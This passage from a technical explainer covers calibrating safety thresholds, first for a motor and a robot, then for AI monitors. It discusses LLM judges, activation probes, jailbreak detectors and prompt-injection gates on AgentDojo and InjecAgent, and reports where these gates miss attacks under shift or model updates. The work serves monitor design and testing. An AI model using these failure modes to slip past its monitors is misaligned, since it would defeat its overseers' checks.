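However, averaging takes time. If readings arrive every half second and the motor warms by 1.5 °C a second, an average of n readings lags behind the true temperature by 0.375(n − 1) °C. The total margin, in °C, is 12.4/√n + 0.375(n − 1). It is smallest with six or seven readings, at 6.9 °C, and rises to 8.7 °C with sixteen.

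A bias is an error that pushes every reading the same way. Suppose the software assumes cool air, so it reads 3 °C low on a hot day. With one reading and θ at 87.6, the miss rate at the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. With sixteen averaged readings and θ at 96.9, it rises to 46%, because a motor at 100 °C now gives an average of about 97. Averaging had allowed the engineer to reduce the margin to 3.1 °C, and the bias takes up nearly all of that margin. The threshold therefore needs a separate allowance for a bias of up to b, which gives θ = L − b − zσ.

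Language-model judges have both random and systematic error. Scoring an email five times and taking the average reduces the variation between runs. If the judge doesn't recognise a diagnosis written in slang, all five scores will be low, so their average will be too.

### Delay and the cost of the margin

A correct alarm can still come too late. Suppose two seconds pass between a reading and the moment the motor loses power, and the temperature can rise by at most 1.5 °C a second. It may rise by 3 °C in that time, so the trigger has to fire by the time the motor reaches 97 °C. With the same 0.1% miss rate, θ falls from 87.6 to 84.6. The full formula is

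θ = L − vT − b − zσ,

where v is the fastest rise and T is the total delay. In the example b is zero.

The margin makes false alarms more common. The table gives the share of single readings that fire at different true temperatures.

| True temperature | θ = 100 | θ = 87.6 | θ = 84.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 °C | almost 0 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 80 °C | almost 0 | 2.9% | 12.5% |
| 90 °C | 0.6% | 73% | 91% |
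| 100 °C | 50% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

A motor that runs steadily at a safe 75 °C sets off the trigger in about 0.8% of readings. Over 100 independent readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 56%. At two readings a second, the robot would probably stop unnecessarily within its first minute.

Requiring two high readings in a row would reduce that chance to under 1%, but it would add half a second of delay and slightly raise the miss rate. Averaging six readings would work even better, since θ could be about 90 and the average would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 °C. The engineer could also fit a better sensor, cut the power faster or keep the motor cooler. Raising θ alone would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

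Repeated readings also give the trigger more chances to detect a danger it missed. Even with θ at 100, ten independent readings would all miss a motor held at exactly 100 °C only about 0.1% of the time. But ten readings take about five seconds, and a motor that is still warming could be 7 °C past the limit by then.

### Guard bands and trip setpoints

Engineers in other fields have calculated such margins for decades. Metrologists, who study measurement, call the margin a guard band. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, covers how inspectors judge from an uncertain measurement whether an item meets a limit. They can compare the reading with the limit itself ("simple acceptance"), as the motor's trigger did with θ at 100, or with a stricter limit ("guarded acceptance").

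A common guard band is twice the standard uncertainty. Here that is 8 °C, so inspectors would accept readings up to 92 °C. If they know nothing else about the motor, a reading of exactly 92 °C means there is a 2.3% chance that its true temperature is above 100 °C. Unlike the miss rate, this figure depends on how common hot motors are. If almost no motors get hot, a reading of 92 °C probably comes from a cool motor with an unusually large error.

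Nuclear engineers use the same kind of margin for the reactor shutdowns described earlier, and the American standard ISA-67.04 sets out the method. Safety analysts first calculate the analytical limit, which is the value at which protective action must begin, given the delay, to keep the plant within its safety limit. Instrument engineers then subtract the uncertainty of the whole measuring channel from this limit to get the trip setpoint. For the motor, the safety limit is 100, the analytical limit is 97 and the setpoint is 84.6.

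A channel has several sources of error. Engineers add biases directly, but they combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the random errors from the sensor, its calibration and its electronics are independent, with standard deviations of 3.5, 1.5 and 1.2 °C, the total is 4.0 °C, whereas adding them directly would give 6.2 °C. If one hot component affects all three, the errors rise together and the calculated total is too small.

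Technicians retest reactor channels at intervals and act when one has drifted too far. An AI developer could copy this by regularly running a fixed set of labelled emails through a judge. The uncertainty calculation is harder to copy, because a judge of private data has no physical reference.

### A margin for learned perception

A fixed threshold treats every approach to danger alike. A control barrier function instead limits how fast a machine may approach, and the limit tightens as the machine gets closer. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. With d as its distance in metres and v as its speed towards the wall in metres per second, the rule could be

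v ≤ d − 0.5.

The robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.6 metres away. The permitted speed reaches zero at 0.5 metres, so a robot that follows the rule never gets closer than that.

The rule depends on the true distance d. If the robot estimates d from camera images with a learned model that is never off by more than 0.3 metres, it can follow v ≤ d̂ − 0.3 − 0.5, where d̂ is the estimate. At an estimated 2 metres, the permitted speed falls from 1.5 to 1.2 metres per second. The original rule allows that speed even if the wall is really at 1.7 metres.

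Dean, Taylor and colleagues developed the general version in 2020 and named it a measurement-robust control barrier function. In more complicated machines, an error about the state also makes the effect of a command uncertain. Their condition therefore subtracts a margin of a + b‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the size of the command, so larger commands need a larger margin. Both a and b grow with the error bound. If that bound is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition, and the guarantee is then lost.

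The approach assumes that the error bound holds for every image the robot acts on. A model with a mean error of 5 centimetres can still exceed the bound if it mistakes a glass door for open space. Developers can estimate the bound from training images, but only for scenes that those images represent well.

### Limiting the chance of a dangerous underestimate

CENTRY, the risk monitor proposed by Banerjee and Raju, instead allows for a rating that is sometimes badly wrong. Its Theorem 16 shows that the probability of the true risk exceeding its budget is at most the probability that the rating dangerously underestimates the risk plus the probability that the rating is above its limit.

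For example, suppose the risk budget is 0.30, the limit on the rating is 0.25, and an underestimate of more than 0.05 counts as dangerous. If the rating is within its limit and at most 0.05 too low, the true risk is at most 0.30, so the risk can exceed the budget only when the rating is above its limit or dangerously underestimates the risk. If the rating is above its limit 3% of the time and dangerously low 2% of the time, the true risk exceeds the budget at most 5% of the time, whether or not the two failures are independent.

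The result depends on the accuracy of the 2% figure, but the monitor can't count its own underestimates because it never observes the true risk. Splitting the risk between datasets, hardware and models is also difficult because, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge, behaviour alone may not be enough to determine how much each contributes. A developer would need outside evidence, such as trials with a known level of harm, for the result to be meaningful in practice.

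### Comparing an upper bound with the limit

When people can check some of a system's answers, random sampling provides such evidence. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe a monitor for classifiers whose data change after deployment, for example when a tumour detector receives images from a new hospital. The hazard is the classifier's error rate over a window of 1,024 recent inputs, and the limit is 20%. People label a random sample from the window, and the trigger fires when

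error rate in the sample + r > 0.20.

The left side is an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the whole window. For n labels and a failure probability δ, the paper gives

r = √(ln(π²n²/6δ) / 2n).

Moving r to the other side of the inequality gives an ordinary threshold of 0.20 − r, where the margin r shrinks as more labels arrive. When the trigger fires, the system hands inputs to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, then schedules either a rollback to an earlier model version or retraining.

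Lamaakal and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate in the window stays within the bound at every step, even if the system decides how many labels to request while it runs. Covering every step requires dividing δ among the steps, which makes r larger. The theorem assumes that each sample is uniformly random and that the loss on each input lies between 0 and 1. The labels also have to be correct. If reviewers tend to defer to the classifier and accept half of its mistakes, a true error rate of 30% will be measured as 15%.

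The formula needs more labels than the published settings seem to supply. The system requests at most 64 labels at a time. With n = 64 and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.30, so the trigger would fire even if the classifier got all 64 right. Bringing r below 0.20 would take about 173 labels with no classifier errors, and more once δ is divided among steps. Yet in the main test the system intervened needlessly in only about 10% of steps. It may have pooled labels from earlier steps or used a tighter bound, but the paper's algorithm includes neither.

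The definition of the hazard also adds a delay because it uses an average over 1,024 inputs. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 50% when a new hospital's images arrive, the average reaches 20% only after about 340 of those images, when they make up a third of the window. Labels take another 50 steps to arrive, so the published algorithm ends its window 50 steps in the past, and the certificate doesn't cover the newest inputs. A shorter window would react faster but contain fewer inputs to sample.

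### Filtering actions by predicted risk

An agent with several options can compare the predicted risk of each with a limit before it acts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, tested this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Every three minutes, a controller chose an insulin dose from incomplete information, since it couldn't observe meals directly. It predicted the near-term risk of each candidate dose and ruled out any with a risk above 0.25. If no dose qualified, it gave the one with the lowest predicted risk.

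The limit can include a margin for prediction error, as the motor's threshold can. If no prediction is off by more than ε, the controller can keep the true risk of every accepted dose within 0.25 by accepting only doses with a predicted risk of at most 0.25 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the adjusted limit is 0.20. The margin gives no protection when every dose is over the limit and the controller has to choose the least risky one.

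Liu and colleagues report an average absolute error of 0.0055 over the final 48 hours of a run. The prediction and the later calculation of risk were on the same side of the 0.25 limit in 98.12% of steps. The predicted risk was above the limit in 47.60% of steps and the later figure in 49.27%. The prediction was therefore wrongly below the limit in about 1.8% of steps and wrongly above it in about 0.1%, so nearly all the disagreements were in the dangerous direction. The mean error was practically zero and did not reveal this imbalance near the limit.

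The team calculated the later figure with the controller's own risk formula, using the glucose level that followed instead of the predicted one. Any danger the formula omits will be missing from both figures, so the later one isn't an independent measure of harm either.

In a test on ten adult patients over 14 days, the controller kept glucose in the target range 82.0% of the time, more than any of the six alternatives. Glucose was dangerously low 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the two most cautious alternatives, though these allowed much more high glucose. Raising the risk limit could substantially increase the time patients spend with low glucose.

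### Noise in the drift monitor

Lamaakal and colleagues tested their monitor on a stream of tissue images from several hospitals. With the upper bound in place, the system never exceeded the 20% limit. A version that selected repairs in the same way but without the bound exceeded the limit for seven steps, and one that only raised alarms exceeded it for 46.

They then added noise to the signals used to detect changes in the data. These signals compare recent inputs with older ones, mostly without labels, and influence how many labels the system requests and which repair it tries.

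| Noise level | Steps above the limit | Steps to recover | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 64 | 12% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 70 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 78 | 18% |

Performance worsened gradually, mainly through slower recovery and more needless interventions. But the test added noise to the change signals and not to the labels, so it doesn't show what happens when the measurement behind the guarantee is wrong. Noise in the change signals can waste labels, whereas a bias shared by the labels can keep the bound below the limit while the classifier fails.

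### A car with late, noisy and missing data

In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) degraded the readings themselves in simulations of a one-tenth-scale self-driving car in crossing traffic. Every 50 milliseconds, the car's controller solves an optimisation problem to plan a path that keeps 60 centimetres from the centre of each other car. The solution gives each of these safety constraints a multiplier that measures how much the plan would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. The score, called dual stress, is a weighted sum of these multipliers. It is high when a collision is hard to avoid, even if the other car is still some way off.

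The team compared this alarm with 15 detectors based on predicted distance, time to collision and required braking. It set all the thresholds on 500 training scenarios, with a 10% limit on false alarms in harmless traffic, and kept them fixed for 2,000 new scenarios. In 309 of these, the car crashed even though braking could initially have prevented it. The stress alarm gave a usable warning in 213 of the 309 cases (69%), and the 15 detectors together did so in 146 (47%). At least one of the two gave a warning in 231 (75%). The team didn't separately tune the combination to the same false-alarm limit, so its 75% can't be fairly compared with the other two percentages.

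In 85 cases only the stress alarm came in time. The team reran each of these with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided the collision in 82. These successes are evidence that full braking works at those moments, but that is close to the team's definition of a usable warning, which is an alarm at least 0.1 seconds before braking could no longer prevent the crash. Because the experiment had no control arm in which the car braked when no alarm had fired, it does not show that braking at the alarm works better than braking at moments set by, say, a timer. Chahine and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they have not yet examined the three crashes that braking failed to prevent.

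The team repeated all 2,000 scenarios with degraded readings and the same thresholds.

| Readings | Crashes that braking could have prevented | Caught only by the stress alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 309 | 85 | 27.5% |
| 50 ms late | 578 | 147 | 25.4% |
| 100 ms late | 969 | 192 | 19.8% |
| Noisy | 289 | 74 | 25.6% |
| 5% missing | 334 | 88 | 26.3% |
| 100 ms late, noisy and 5% missing | 1,066 | 181 | 17.0% |

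Delay had by far the worst effect. A delay of a tenth of a second tripled the number of such crashes. At its planned speed of 3 metres per second, the car travels 30 centimetres in that time, half of the 60 centimetres it is supposed to keep clear. Neither the controller nor the thresholds allowed for this distance, which amounts to setting the vT term in the motor's formula to zero.

When readings arrived 100 milliseconds late, the 15 detectors caught 169 crashes that the stress alarm missed, up from 18. With all three faults together, they caught 308 that it missed. The two kinds of alarm therefore complemented each other more when the data were worse. The results for degraded readings count only crashes, so they don't show whether false alarms stayed near 10%. All the other cars moved in straight lines at constant speed, which favours detectors that extrapolate their paths.

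### When no reading arrives

A trigger also needs a rule for when s doesn't exist. In *Dual Stress*, the optimiser sometimes finds no plan that meets every requirement and returns no multipliers, so the monitor keeps using the last valid score. This rule is simple, and Chahine and colleagues fixed it before collecting data. But the optimiser is most likely to fail in the hardest situations, so the last valid score may come from just before the danger became serious.

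It is safer to let an old reading grow more alarming with age. If the last estimate of the motor's temperature was s₀ and it is now t seconds old, the trigger can fire when

s₀ + vt ≥ θ.

If θ is 84.6 °C and the temperature can rise by at most 1.5 °C a second, the robot can go without data for about 6.4 seconds after a reading of 75 °C, and about 3 seconds after a reading of 80 °C. Missing labels also make the drift monitor's trigger more likely to fire, because they leave n small and r large. When Lamaakal and colleagues increased the label delay from 50 to 100 steps, recovery took 78 steps instead of 62, but the system spent only one step above the limit.

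Any such rule can break when a measurement fails. Software often represents a failed measurement by a special value, NaN ("not a number"), and standard computer arithmetic treats every size comparison with NaN as false. A gate that blocks an action if s ≥ θ will therefore allow it when s is NaN, while a gate that allows the action only if s < θ will block it, even though the two gates behave identically for ordinary numbers. Recording a missing score as 0 is just as dangerous, since 0 usually means perfectly safe.

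Whether a system should treat a missing reading as dangerous depends on what its fallback does. Holding back an email until the judge is working again does little harm, so a gate on emails should block by default. The airline gates described earlier do the opposite when they crash. A robot on a pavement can usually stop safely, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway whenever it loses a reading creates a new hazard. In such cases, a short wait that depends on the last reading is better than reacting at once or not at all.

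Extra sensors make missing readings less of a problem. With three sensors and a rule that any two can trip the system, one sensor can fail without disabling the trigger. If each sensor has a false-alarm rate of 0.8% at 75 °C and their errors are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is about 0.02%. A shared bias, such as software that assumes cool air for all three, would remove most of the benefit.

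### Firing on a prediction

The delay margin always allows for the motor's fastest possible warming. A predictive trigger instead estimates how the temperature will change, so it can wait if the temperature is steady and fire early if it is rising.

A prediction also has errors. The simplest way to predict the motor's temperature in two seconds is to take the change over the last second, double it and add it to the current reading. If the noise in the two readings is independent, the result has a standard deviation of 14.4 °C, compared with 4 °C for a single reading. A 0.1% miss rate would then need a margin of 45 °C, whereas the delay allowance that the prediction replaces is only 3 °C. A model of how motors heat up could be far more accurate, but its mistakes would become part of the prediction error.

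*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction to AI agents and driving software. Its monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one situation leads to another in recorded runs. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability of that step is about 17%. The monitor combines these step probabilities to estimate the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe situation, such as a stove left on for too long with nobody there.

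Wang and colleagues set a minimum for the probability of staying safe. Reversing that scale makes the score the predicted probability of a violation and θ one minus their minimum. The table gives the average warning time in four of their seven driving scenarios and the rate of false alarms on safe drives.

| | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
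| Failing to stop at a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Collision during a left turn | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Another collision | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive. An alarm that always fires will fire early, so that figure isn't evidence that the monitor can predict danger. The useful results are at θ = 0.7, where the monitor raised no false alarms and gave more than 12 seconds' warning in some scenarios. In others it gave less than half a second, and each check takes about a tenth of a second.

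In the tests with a simulated household robot, stopping early reduced unsafe runs but also left far fewer tasks completed. Without the monitor, 40.6% of runs ended unsafely and 59.4% completed the task. When the monitor halted the robot at a predicted risk above 0.1, unsafe runs fell to 2.6% and completed runs to 10.4%. When the monitor instead warned the robot's language model at the same threshold and let it reconsider, 14.1% of runs ended unsafely and 47.7% completed the task.

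The predicted probability could be wrong because the model was built from too little data. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs for each scenario, but by their own analysis, estimating the probability of a violation to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes at least 185 driving runs. More recordings would reduce this error. The probability could also be wrong because the model assumes that what happens next depends only on the current situation. A robot that has just promised to fetch a parcel is more likely to leave the kitchen than one that hasn't, but a model that doesn't record the promise predicts the same risk for both. More recordings would only make that shared figure more precise, so the developer has to add the promise to the model.

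## When deployment differs from the calibration data

A threshold calibrated on one set of cases is right only for similar cases. Conformal risk control formalizes this by assuming that calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable. If that assumption fails, a gate's miss rate can rise for months with no change to its code or θ, because the scores reaching it have changed.

Suppose the email judge's scores follow bell curves, with a mean of 0.70 for dangerous emails, a mean of 0.30 for safe ones and a standard deviation of 0.12 for both. At θ = 0.50, both error rates are 4.8%. The company then opens an office abroad, and the judge scores every email in the new language a little lower or higher than a comparable email in the original language.

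| Change in all scores | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| +0.06 | 1.5% | 12.2% |
| none | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| −0.06 | 12.2% | 1.5% |
| −0.12 | 25.2% | 0.4% |

The AUC is 99% in every row because all the scores move together and keep their order. With 50 dangerous and 950 safe emails, the largest drop in scores cuts alarms from 93 to 41. The gate then seems to have improved to someone who counts only alarms or complaints.

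### What moves the scores

New users are the most obvious reason deployment differs from the calibration data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), points out that curated collections of harmless prompts can differ greatly from what real users type. A threshold set on such a collection may have a very different false-alarm rate in deployment.

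*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) measured how large the difference can be for models that process both images and text. For two families of models, thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms gave averages of 35% and 34% on a second dataset. Recalibrating the thresholds on safe examples from that dataset brought the averages down to 5.0% and 4.7%. But at the new thresholds the scores caught only 13% and 7% of the dangerous cases, and the ceiling for the same scores was barely higher, so they were still nearly useless on the new data.

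A new language does not always reduce performance this much. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested classifiers of harmful requests in languages with little training data. For Google's Gemma, a classifier adjusted with examples from one such language had an F1 score of 0.912 in that language and 0.908 in the others. For Llama, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

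*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), failed to generalise from short training inputs to very long ones. Training on long inputs helped but cost more than ten times as much for similar results. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing could swing the scores of guard models, which are classifiers trained to rate the safety of text, and that smaller guard models were less consistent than larger ones.

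The other causes are updates to the monitor or to the model it monitors. A new version of a judge may rank emails exactly as the old one did but give a score of 0.45 where the old one gave 0.55. Updates to the monitored model also affect probes, because they change the activations that probes read. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that ordinary released updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while the AUC changed little. Some updates were harmless. For example, the rate changed by less than a factor of two between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

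A shift can also make a system too cautious to be useful. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated models to answer only when their confidence was high enough. For Qwen and Gemma, a threshold calibrated on one multiple-choice test was so strict on another that the models answered no questions. *CARE* (2026), which controls omissions in medical summaries, calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. The violation rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and was 15.5% in the other. Violation rates had been well below the limit before the shift, and this margin absorbed much of the shift's effect.

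### An average can hide a badly protected group

A change in the mix of cases can raise the miss rate even when the judge scores each kind of email as before. The earlier gate misses 5% of dangerous emails, all of them among the 10% that contain medical details, so the miss rate for people whose medical details are in the emails is already 50%. If the company starts serving clinics and such emails rise to 50% of the dangerous ones, the overall miss rate becomes 25%.

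*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) studies the same problem within an agent's tool calls. An agent that pays an invoice may take the amount from an email, but hidden text in the email should never determine the account. The paper therefore sorts the fields of each call by role. A target specifies where an action goes, a credential authorizes it, a command specifies what to run, and content is material such as an email body. A field counts as a violation if untrusted text changed it against the user's intent and the gate let it through.

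If a role makes up a share p of all fields and the overall violation rate is at most α, the rate within that role can be as high as α/p. Targets made up about 12% of fields, so an overall limit of 1% allows roughly 8% of targets to be violations. To address this, the team runs the conformal calibration separately for each role, with its own threshold and limit. The score compares a field's similarity to the untrusted text with its similarity to the user's request. If a field scores too high, the system restores a trusted value or refuses the call.

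The team tested this on recorded runs of six models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks of planted instructions. On InjecAgent, a single threshold with a 10% limit kept overall violations at 2.9% but let through every attacked target. The table gives the averages for the six models. A task counts as completed only if it still succeeds when flagged calls are refused.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
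|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One threshold for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| One threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

The separate thresholds blocked every attack but also most of the useful work. Restoring trusted values instead of refusing calls raised the share of tasks completed to 25.2%, compared with 35.0% for the single threshold.

The results for each role depend on how much data that role has. Every model had 145 to 531 target fields for calibration, enough to certify a limit of 1%. With the limit at 2%, no model had more than 0.3% violations among targets. Credential fields were much rarer. Each model had at most 22, and sometimes none. The lowest limit the rule could certify for credentials averaged 6.7% with GPT-4o and 63.6% with Qwen2.5-7B.

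Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands. They observed no credential violations, but the guarantee applies only to the pool as a whole. If credentials made up one in 20 of the pooled fields, a 1% limit on violations across the pool would allow violations in 20% of credential fields. Certifying a 1% limit for credentials alone with 95% confidence takes about 300 credential fields with no violations. The six models together had about 91, which supports a limit of about 3%.

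The limits also depend on how common attacks are, because the violation rate includes harmless fields in its denominator. In these benchmarks, attacks affected 85% to 94% of targets, so the violation rate was close to the share of attacks missed. A developer who calibrated on traffic with only 1% of targets under attack could meet a 1% limit while letting every attack through. The team offers a version calibrated only on attacked fields, which avoids this problem.

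The team tested for shift by applying the same thresholds to eight new combinations of attack and model. The role-specific thresholds stayed within a 2% limit in all eight. A single conformal threshold did so in 57.5% of cases, averaged over repeated splits of the data. Role-specific thresholds did just as well without the conformal correction, so the robustness came from separating the thresholds by role. The role-specific thresholds also interfered with nearly a third of harmless fields, so their general strictness may also have helped.

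With fixed thresholds, the only guarantee after a shift is

new violation rate ≤ α + TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any one event. In the email example, a drop of 0.06 in the scores corresponds to a TV of about 0.20. The same bound applied to the miss rate would allow 24.5%, twice the actual 12.2%. A developer also has to know how far the new conditions differ before the bound is any use, which takes data from the new conditions.

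### Monitors that read a model's activations

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether good activation monitors also make good alarms. It chose thresholds on one set of cases to limit false alarms to 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then applied them unchanged to another set. The table shows the results for monitors that combined activations with the visible text.

| What the monitor predicts | AUC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting | False alarms at the 10% setting |
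|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.80 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

In the third row, a threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit on new cases. The agent ran in AgentDojo, and the monitor read its activations just after it received a tool result containing a planted instruction. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any harmless run triggered the monitor. The new cases had the same agent, attack and thresholds as the calibration cases, but different user tasks. A threshold meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 20.0%, or 18.7% with activations alone. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration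 cases, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%. A monitor that used only the visible text also reached 20.0%, so the problem is not limited to monitors that read activations.

Another version of this monitor averaged the activations over the whole request. It ranked individual runs with an AUC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction. With 100 safe cases for calibration, the rule sets θ at the second-highest safe score, so two harmless cases with very high scores can push θ above the scores of all the dangerous cases, even if the monitor ranks most pairs of safe and dangerous cases correctly.

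The browser agent had too few safe calibration cases to set any threshold. It had 23, but a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate required 59 and a 10% limit required 29, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-alarm rate was therefore zero, which can look like a success. Ray's gates also had too little data, but they blocked everything because Ray had calibrated them to limit misses instead of false alarms.

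In the AgentDojo test, too, the average false-alarm rate hid a higher rate in one group of tasks. At the 5% setting, the text-only monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the messaging program Slack, so its rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

Gao concludes that none of the four settings produced a validated alarm. In the first two, adding activations caught more than the text-based monitor alone at the 5% setting, so the study doesn't show that activation monitors are useless. The AgentDojo evidence is limited because it covers one small model and one type of attack, and its 38 dangerous cases fell below the minimum of 40 that Gao set in advance.

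### A block changes what the agent does next

In all of these examples the outside world changed, but a gate can also cause the shift. Recordings made without the gate don't include what the agent tries after being blocked.

Ray proves with a small example that more recordings of this kind can't solve the problem. Two assistants each make two proposals, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. Each assistant's first proposal has some probability, say 20%, of being a violation. If that proposal goes through, the second is always harmless. Recordings made without a gate therefore look the same for both assistants, and the judge's ROC curve is also the same.

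Assistants A and B differ only in what they propose after a block. A proposes something harmless, while B proposes a new violation with a probability of, say, 30%. A gate that must let no violation through has to block the first proposal from either assistant, because the score doesn't distinguish violations from harmless proposals. With A, the gate can allow the second proposal, so it blocks an average of 0.8 harmless proposals per run. With B, it has to block the second as well, which raises the average to 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. If the developer assumed that B behaved like A and let the gate allow the second proposal, 30% of B's runs would end in a violation.

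Ray also ran a real agent, based on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, θ = 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, θ = 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge's gate stopped many more attacks than the larger judge's, even though the smaller judge had been far worse at using the source of an instruction in Ray's test on fixed pairs. The thresholds explain much of this difference. In the travel tasks, no call reached the 0.7 threshold with the larger judge, so its gate did nothing there. The overall effect of the larger judge's gate could be due to chance.

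Much of the stricter gate's success came from blocking so many calls. A gate that blocked calls at random, at the same rate in each group of tasks, would leave about 14 successful attacks if each attack needed a single call, and about 5 if each needed two. Ray did not compare the gate with a random one, so it is hard to tell how much the judge's ability to pick out harmful calls contributed. The harm to ordinary work is clearer. In the 560 episodes of office work, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%.

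The paired runs described earlier, in which five attacks succeeded only with a gate, used the stricter gate. With the lighter gate, 22 attacks succeeded only when it was on and 29 only when it was off, a net reduction of seven. Ray takes the attacks that occurred only with a gate as proof that blocking changes an agent's course. Some may be due to chance, though, because the agent's behavior varied between runs. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in one round of the same 389 paired tasks and 38 in another. The logical point from the two assistants doesn't depend on these counts.

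Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for completed tasks have this weakness. They replayed fixed recordings, so they couldn't measure whether an agent would have recovered after a refusal or done something worse.

### Recalibration and drift tests

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate with labelled cases from the new conditions. When Rahman and colleagues recalibrated after a shift, their role-specific thresholds met the 2% limit in 97.5% of cases, compared with 89.4% for thresholds refitted without the conformal correction. The new data must include enough dangerous cases, which may take months to collect, and the old threshold stays in use until then. If the gate itself causes the shift, the developer has to record runs with the gate switched on. The new θ may change the agent's behaviour again, so one round of recalibration may not be enough.

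Live traffic is plentiful but has no labels. Suppose a developer treats all of it as safe and sets θ so that the gate blocks the highest-scoring 1%. If attacks grow to 2% of traffic and have the highest scores, θ rises into their range and the gate lets half of them through. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* found that repairs estimated from live traffic were biased or vulnerable to changes in how common attacks were. Thresholds reset on trusted harmless prompts returned to their target.

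A drift test can tell the developer when to recalibrate. The same study compared three kinds of test after model updates:

- Measuring the false-alarm rate at the deployed θ on trusted harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates.
- Measuring how well the scores ranked cases missed most of them.
- Looking for any change in the distribution caught most of them, but also raised the alarm for about half of the harmless updates.

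Checking whether the false-alarm rate has risen takes relatively few prompts. If the rate should be 1%, then 1,000 prompts should produce about ten alarms. A developer who investigates at 17 or more would detect a doubling of the rate about 78% of the time, with a 3% chance of investigating when the rate has not risen.

Stored prompts can reveal a change in the instrument, such as an updated judge, but not a change in the traffic. Their scores would be the same after the company opened its foreign office. Harmless prompts also don't directly measure misses. If employees start describing illnesses in slang, the scores of dangerous emails may fall while every harmless test prompt scores as before.

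### Adjusting the threshold online

Conformal Decision Theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without a fixed calibration set. It adjusts the system's caution after every action. For a gate, the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is 1 if a dangerous action got through at step t and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each miss lowers θ by 0.095 and every other step raises it by 0.005. Nineteen steps without a miss cancel one miss, so θ holds steady when one step in 20 is a miss.

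Adding up the adjustments over T steps shows that the average loss is exactly α + (θ₀ − θ_T)/(ηT), where θ₀ is the starting threshold and θ_T the final one. If scores are never negative, the gate blocks everything once θ reaches 0. Misses then stop and θ rises again, so it can never fall below −η. The average loss is therefore at most

α + (θ₀/η + 1)/T.

With a starting value of θ₀ = 0.5, the limit is 11% after 100 steps and 5.6% after 1,000. The limit holds regardless of where the next case comes from, including new users, updated models and agents that react to blocks.

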